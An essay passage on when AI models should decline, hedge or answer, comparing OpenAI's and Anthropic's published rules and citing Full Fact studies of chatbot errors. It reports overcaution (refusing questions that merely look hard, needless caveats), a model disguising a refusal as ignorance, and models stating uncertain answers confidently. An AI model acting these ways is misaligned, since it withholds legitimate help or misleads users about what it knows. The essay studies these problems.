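The threshold for declining depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value, not only on their ranking. Suppose a plain right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, declining 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a plain wrong answer −3. The model should then decline when its chance of being right is below 38%, hedge when it is between 38% and 93%, and answer plainly above that. If it could not hedge, it should decline below 75%, so with these values, allowing hedges cuts the range in which it declines by about half.

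OpenAI wants its models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does, and to be more explicit about it when a mistake could cause serious harm.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the solution to a problem from AIME, the mathematics competition. The best reply is a correct solution. Trying several approaches and admitting failure is a minor issue, as is giving a wrong answer while pointing out the doubtful step. A confident wrong solution and "This question is too hard for me" are both violations. OpenAI therefore tolerates declining after a real attempt, but not declining because a question looks difficult.

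These rules come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason before answering. Some of the examples may have changed.

The honesty section of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets standards for Claude's answers but doesn't rank their outcomes. Claude should say when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Needless hedging and bluffing both break this rule. Anthropic calls giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice" and treats it as a breach of honesty.

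Anthropic also tells Claude that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe, and that being too cautious is as real a risk as being harmful or dishonest. The faults it lists include wishy-washy replies, unnecessary caveats, too many clarifying questions in simple tasks, and medical or legal answers made poor by excessive caution. Most of this guidance is about needless fear of harm, and none of it specifies how sure Claude must be before stating a drug dose.

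OpenAI and Anthropic differ on whether a model may disguise a refusal as a lack of knowledge. If a user tries to get the model to confirm that certain chemicals make a weapon, OpenAI allows it to reply that it isn't aware of any such use. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission and expects such cases to be very rare. Anthropic wants Claude to say when it isn't helping, even if it doesn't say why, so that people can look for help elsewhere.

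Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec. GPT-4o followed the rules in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies and may have favoured its own, and the totals don't show how well the models followed the rules on uncertainty. Anthropic found that Opus 5 sometimes confidently stated answers it was unsure of, a clear departure from the company's own standard.

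User feedback also affects how models hedge. In March 2026, OpenAI said that user feedback had led it to reduce unnecessary caveats, dead ends and "overly declarative phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant. Users who can spot an annoying caveat may still not notice when a missing one would have saved them from an error.

### The case for declining more

The strongest reason for models to decline more is that people often miss errors, as participants did in the 2024 study of older GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models. Forum AI found many precise-sounding mistakes in chatbots' answers, such as a stock price off by a few dollars. Gemini put the rise in some Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%, and nothing in its answer would alert a reader who didn't already know that the approved average was about 22%.

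People who use chatbots most also tend to trust them. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that 43% of Britons who use AI daily to find facts rate their trust in chatbots at 6 out of 10 or higher, the same share as for broadsheet newspapers. One in nine say they have never encountered a hallucination, though some of them have probably seen one without noticing. According to the second International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, people follow bad advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or trust the system over their own judgment.

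When errors are serious, even readers who catch many of them would not justify much more guessing. Suppose a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the confidence threshold for answering is 90%. If readers catch half of the errors, and a caught error loses nothing, the average loss falls to 4.5 points and the threshold to 82%. They would have to catch nine errors in ten to lower it to 47%.

The main objection to declining is that it prevents only errors in answers the model is unsure about. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, shows why this matters. Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of them by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff judged the answers on accuracy, consistency,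 openness about sources and uncertainty, use of current information, and balance on civic questions.

Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. A model may assign high confidence to a figure that was correct when it was trained, so a higher confidence threshold would not stop it from giving that figure. A search would be more likely to help. Several models also presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. Asking where the user lived or listing the rules for each nation would have been better than answering "I don't know".

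Full Fact also found a few clear inconsistencies, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer. A person who asks only once can't tell that a chatbot would answer differently another day. Kalai and colleagues asked the model twice and declined if the answers differed, which might catch some of these cases.

An earlier trial by Full Fact better supports declining. Over five months, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors. Most of the models asked about an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight wrongly said it was real. Some models corrected errors days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. Before anyone has checked a picture, a search may find nothing reliable, and the best reply is that nobody has confirmed it. Neither exercise measured what readers did with the answers, and 22 questions are too few to estimate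 how often chatbots make such mistakes in general.

### The case for answering and showing doubt

The opposing view is that only the person asking knows how much harm a mistake would do and where else they could look. A model that declines takes away both their choice of whether to rely on an answer and the information they need to make that choice. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people got more medical questions right with the help of hedged answers, even though some of those answers were wrong. In the AI Security Institute's experiment, people who used chatbots became better informed, even when the chatbots had instructions to be more persuasive.

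But a hedge is useful only if it appears on the answers that need it and people have some way to check them. Preference tuning can remove hedges that a model should keep, and the gap between 52% and 84% reliance for two similar phrases suggests that readers don't interpret hedges consistently. Full Fact (2026) argues that people increasingly receive ready-made summaries instead of finding sources and weighing the evidence themselves. As this becomes more common, a hedge will be less likely to prompt them to check.

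For questions people can easily check, the evidence favours a hedged answer over "I don't know". It doesn't support relying on a hedge for a medicine dose, because participants in Kim and colleagues' study still followed some of the wrong medical answers. A model that is unsure about a dose should send the person to a pharmacist or a reliable reference, and give any general information it is confident about.

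Some companies feed a model's answers straight into another program, with no person reading them. In these cases, OpenAI tells the model to return exactly the requested format and not to ask clarifying questions. A hedge in words would break the format or go unread. The company has to set a confidence threshold itself, or request a confidence score with each answer, and decide what to do with answers below the threshold.
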